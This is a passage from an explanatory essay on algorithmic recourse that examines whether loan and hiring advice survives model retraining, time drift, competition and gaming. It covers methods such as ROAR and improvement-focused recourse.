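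Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on model changes based on real data. They generated recommendations from one model, trained a second on different data, and checked whether the recommendations still worked. The second model was trained on a corrected version of German credit records, later loans to small businesses in California, or students at a different Portuguese school. Each cell below gives the average L1 distance, followed by the share of recommendations that worked under the second model. Both models were logistic regressions, and at least 98% of the recommendations had worked under the first.

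| Method | Corrected credit records | Later business loans | Different school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 1.02 / 54% | 3.57 / 31% | 8.37 / 29% |
| Ustun and colleagues | 0.85 / 53% | 1.50 / 16% | 5.29 / 43% |
| ROAR | 3.13 / 94% | 3.14 / 98% | 10.88 / 67% |

For the business loans, the recommendations that required the least change failed five times out of six. Nearly all of ROAR's worked, but they required roughly twice as much change. Upadhyay and colleagues say that ROAR, their method, doesn't require substantially more change, but on the credit records it required more than three times as much as either older method. The direction of a change also matters, because the business loan recommendations from Wachter and colleagues' method required more change than ROAR's and still mostly failed.

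ROAR did less well with a neural network on the credit records, where its advice worked for 78% of people under the original model and 72% under the corrected one. It computes its advice from a linear approximation of the network, which may be why some of the advice failed even under the original model.

The method assumes that the lender's next model will lie within Δ, and someone has to choose how large Δ is. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) uses the same framework and lets the opponent pick models that perform very differently from the original on the data. As a result, people may have to make larger changes to protect against models that no lender would use. *ElliCE* considers only models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. This makes sense if the lender retrains on similar data, but these models may not include the one a lender would use after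 a recession.

### When the margin runs out

A fixed margin also doesn't account for how long the advice takes to follow. Suppose rising living costs reduce the applicant's savings by $2,000 a year, lowering their score by one point each time. With an $8,000 raise and no other change, they fall below 70 almost immediately. With a $10,000 raise, they have two years before that happens. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually use it up, even if the lender never changes its model.

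The lender could give new advice when the applicant returns, but following it would also take time. De Toni and colleagues give the example of someone who finishes a degree, then learns that it is no longer enough and that she now needs a higher income.

Their own method forecasts how the person's features might develop, samples possible futures, and looks for an action that works across them. They tested it on three datasets, to which they added simulated trends. The table compares it with nearest counterfactuals that include a safety margin, for people who acted at step 50 or step 100 of the simulation:

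| Dataset | Nearest with margin, step 50 | Nearest with margin, step 100 | Forecast, step 50 | Forecast, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 99% | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 51% | 100% | 78% |
| Loan | 91% | 17% | 82% | 72% |

The loan results show both the value and the risk of forecasting. Income followed a trend, so the forecasting method included it in its advice while the others left it out. But the method's success rate at step 100 had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across ten runs. On COMPAS, the forecasting method underestimated the trend, and another causal method with a small fixed margin had a higher success rate at step 100 (87%).

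The forecasting method assumes that past trends will continue and that the model stays the same. De Toni and colleagues had to simulate the trends because banks don't usually publish records of people who reapply. The results therefore show that advice can fail quickly if circumstances drift, but not how quickly real applicants' circumstances drift.

### When everyone follows the advice

Advice can also fail when many people follow it. Suppose the lender can fund 40 loans and receives 100 applications, and exactly 40 applicants reach the threshold score of 70. Of the 60 it refuses, 20 follow the advice and raise their scores to 70. Now 60 people qualify for 40 loans, so the lender raises the threshold. Those who scored well above 70 the first time still qualify, but the 20 who only just reached 70 are probably refused again.

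Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tested this on four real and two simulated datasets. When everyone who could reach the old threshold did so, they put in effort but did barely better than if nobody had received advice. Higher targets led to better results. In one test on Californian income data, letting people make changes up to six times as large raised the share of refused people who got approved from 9.6% to 51.4%, but their average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Setting the same target for everyone achieved almost the same approval rate with an average effort of 0.61.

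But raising the targets can't increase the number of loans. If the lender approves 40% of applicants, each newly approved person takes somebody else's place, and the more people add a margin, the larger the margin each of them needs. In a test on German credit data, the approval rate among those initially refused was 31.2% when everybody followed their advice and 20.9% when only half did. With half as many people acting, there were still two-thirds as many approvals, because those who acted faced less competition. Jabbari's method assumes that the lender can predict who will follow its advice and can coordinate the targets it gives them, but a single applicant choosing a margin doesn't have that information.

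### Changing the score or the outcome

The lender may also have a good reason to stop rewarding a change. Researchers distinguish gaming, such as depositing borrowed money until the loan is approved, from improvement, which makes the person more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* gives the example of gaming a credit score by opening dummy credit card accounts. De Toni and colleagues imagine a university that counts the books in an applicant's home because the number correlates with academic performance. An applicant who bought 1,000 books would get a better score but wouldn't become a better student without reading them.

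Here counterfactuals most resemble adversarial examples, such as the subtly altered pictures that fool image classifiers. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, describe the two as formally equivalent and argue that they differ in what the changes mean. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* distinguishes them partly by their relation to the true label, which for a loan is whether the person would repay. A photo of a cat still shows a cat after a few pixels are altered, so a model that changes its answer is wrong, but an applicant who gets a raise may really have become a safer borrower.

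The same tension affects how lenders train their models. *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (2020) adapts a technique that normally makes models harder to fool to encourage adversarial examples instead, so that more people have recourse. This helps applicants if the changes they make improve their ability to repay. Otherwise, the lender has made its model easier to game and will have a reason to replace it.

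König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study what happens when a model is retrained on people who followed its advice. In their example, a company screens applicants for software jobs with a model that gives higher scores to people who have a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for a degree teaches people skills, while GitHub activity is mostly a result of having them, and applicants can fake it with a tool that posts something every day. If many of them do, activity stops predicting skill, and the retrained model stops using it.

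People who followed the advice honestly lose out too. Suppose so many applicants deposit borrowed money that the invented lender cuts the points it gives for each $1,000 of savings from 0.5 to 0.2 and changes nothing else in its rule. An applicant who really saved the recommended $16,000 now scores 48 + 5.6 + 8 = 61.6, slightly less than the 62 they started with.

König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice in five simulated settings and one based on college admissions data. In each, people could change one cause of the outcome and one effect of it. Nearest counterfactuals and the causal method by Karimi and colleagues both recommended changing the effect, and after the model was retrained, it accepted far fewer of the people who had followed this advice. In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate dropped by nearly 80%. When the advice was to change the cause, acceptance rates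 stayed the same in every setting. But the researchers had deliberately made the effects easier to change, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real advice would have this problem.

Their remedy is improvement-focused recourse, which *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) introduced. For the lender, it would look for

$$\min_a\ \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{the person would repay} \mid x, a) \ge t,$$

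where $t$ is a chosen probability, such as 0.9. Other causal methods require that the model probably approves the person after action $a$. This one requires that the person probably repays, and relies on the model being accurate enough to recognise the improvement. It therefore needs to know what causes repayment as well as how the features affect one another. It may also demand more effort, since it would rule out the GitHub tool and might recommend a degree that takes two years.

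Even advice to change a real cause can stop working once the model is retrained on people who followed it. In an example by König and colleagues, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts anyone whose profile gives them at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It tells rejected applicants to get a degree. But these applicants tend to work less well independently, which the company doesn't record, and only about 18% of them are qualified even after they graduate. Suppose the company retrains on 100 records, 20 of them from people who followed the advice. The other 80 include 40 people with degrees, of whom 22 are qualified. About 4 of the 20 new graduates are qualified, so the total is 26 out of 60 people with degrees, or 43%. This is below the 50% threshold, so the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one.

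König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes is safe under certain conditions, for example if the unrecorded influences on a person are drawn afresh before they reapply. This may hold for someone's mood on the day of an assessment, but probably not for their ability to work independently.

Repeated retraining may not produce a stable model either. On partly simulated loan data, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* found that it soon did when people's responses were weak, but not when they were strong. An applicant in the second situation would face approval requirements that kept changing.

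### Who should carry the risk?

Defenders of the nearest counterfactual can reply that these failures are a reason for lenders to keep their word, and that applicants shouldn't have to do extra work in case they don't. A safety margin means more work for everyone who follows the advice, including people for whom the smaller change would have been enough. Suppose that 50 of 100 refused applicants could get an $8,000 raise, that only 35 could get $10,000, and that there is a 20% chance of the threshold rising to 72. Advising the smaller raise leads to 40 loans on average, and advising the larger one leads to 35. The margin leads to more loans only if the chance of a rise is above 30%.

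Adding a safety margin can also burden some groups more than others. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested three methods with safety margins, including ROAR and ElliCE, in 7,020 runs across 39 datasets. Advice that survived more model changes tended to move people towards profiles where favourable outcomes were most common in the data, which were often the profiles of the majority. On most datasets, such advice also came with a wider gap between groups in social burden, which is the average effort recourse requires multiplied by the group's refusal rate. Some methods kept recommending larger changes even after nearly all their advice already worked, so people would have to do more for no extra security.

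Ganesh and colleagues want lenders to share the burden. When a lender updates its model, it can train several that are about equally good and use the one that keeps the most old advice valid. If a recommendation has probability $p$ of working under a randomly chosen model, the probability that it works under at least one of $k$ models is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If advice has a 50% chance of working under any one model, the chance that it works under at least one is 87.5% with three models and 99.9% with ten. But the formula applies to one person at a time and treats the models as independent draws, while a lender has to use the same model for everyone. The advice might work for 80 out of 100 applicants under one model and for a different 80 under another. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models made more of the advice work, especially where about half of it had worked before, and didn't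 widen the gaps between groups. Some advice still failed in some cases, and the method doesn't protect someone who applies to another lender.

A lender could go further and promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. It would write down the target and approve anyone who reached it within, say, three years, whatever model it was using by then. Upadhyay and colleagues start from a similar principle, that a lender must be able to approve anyone who fully carries out its advice. In the example above, a promise would lead to 50 loans, because the lender would approve everyone who got the $8,000 raise even if the threshold rose. The applicant could then safely aim for the nearest counterfactual or whichever option was easiest.

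The lender would take on the risk instead. If it raised its threshold because more borrowers were defaulting, it would still have to lend to some people it now considered too risky, and a loan they couldn't repay might also harm them. If it had a fixed amount to lend, new applicants would have to wait. A promise would also reward gaming for as long as it lasted. A careful lender would therefore promise approval only for changes that make repayment more likely, and might ask for proof that savings weren't borrowed.

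The lender would also have to include in the promise the lowest savings and shortest tenure it would accept alongside the raise. It would still refuse an applicant who fell slightly short of the target, unless it allowed some leeway.
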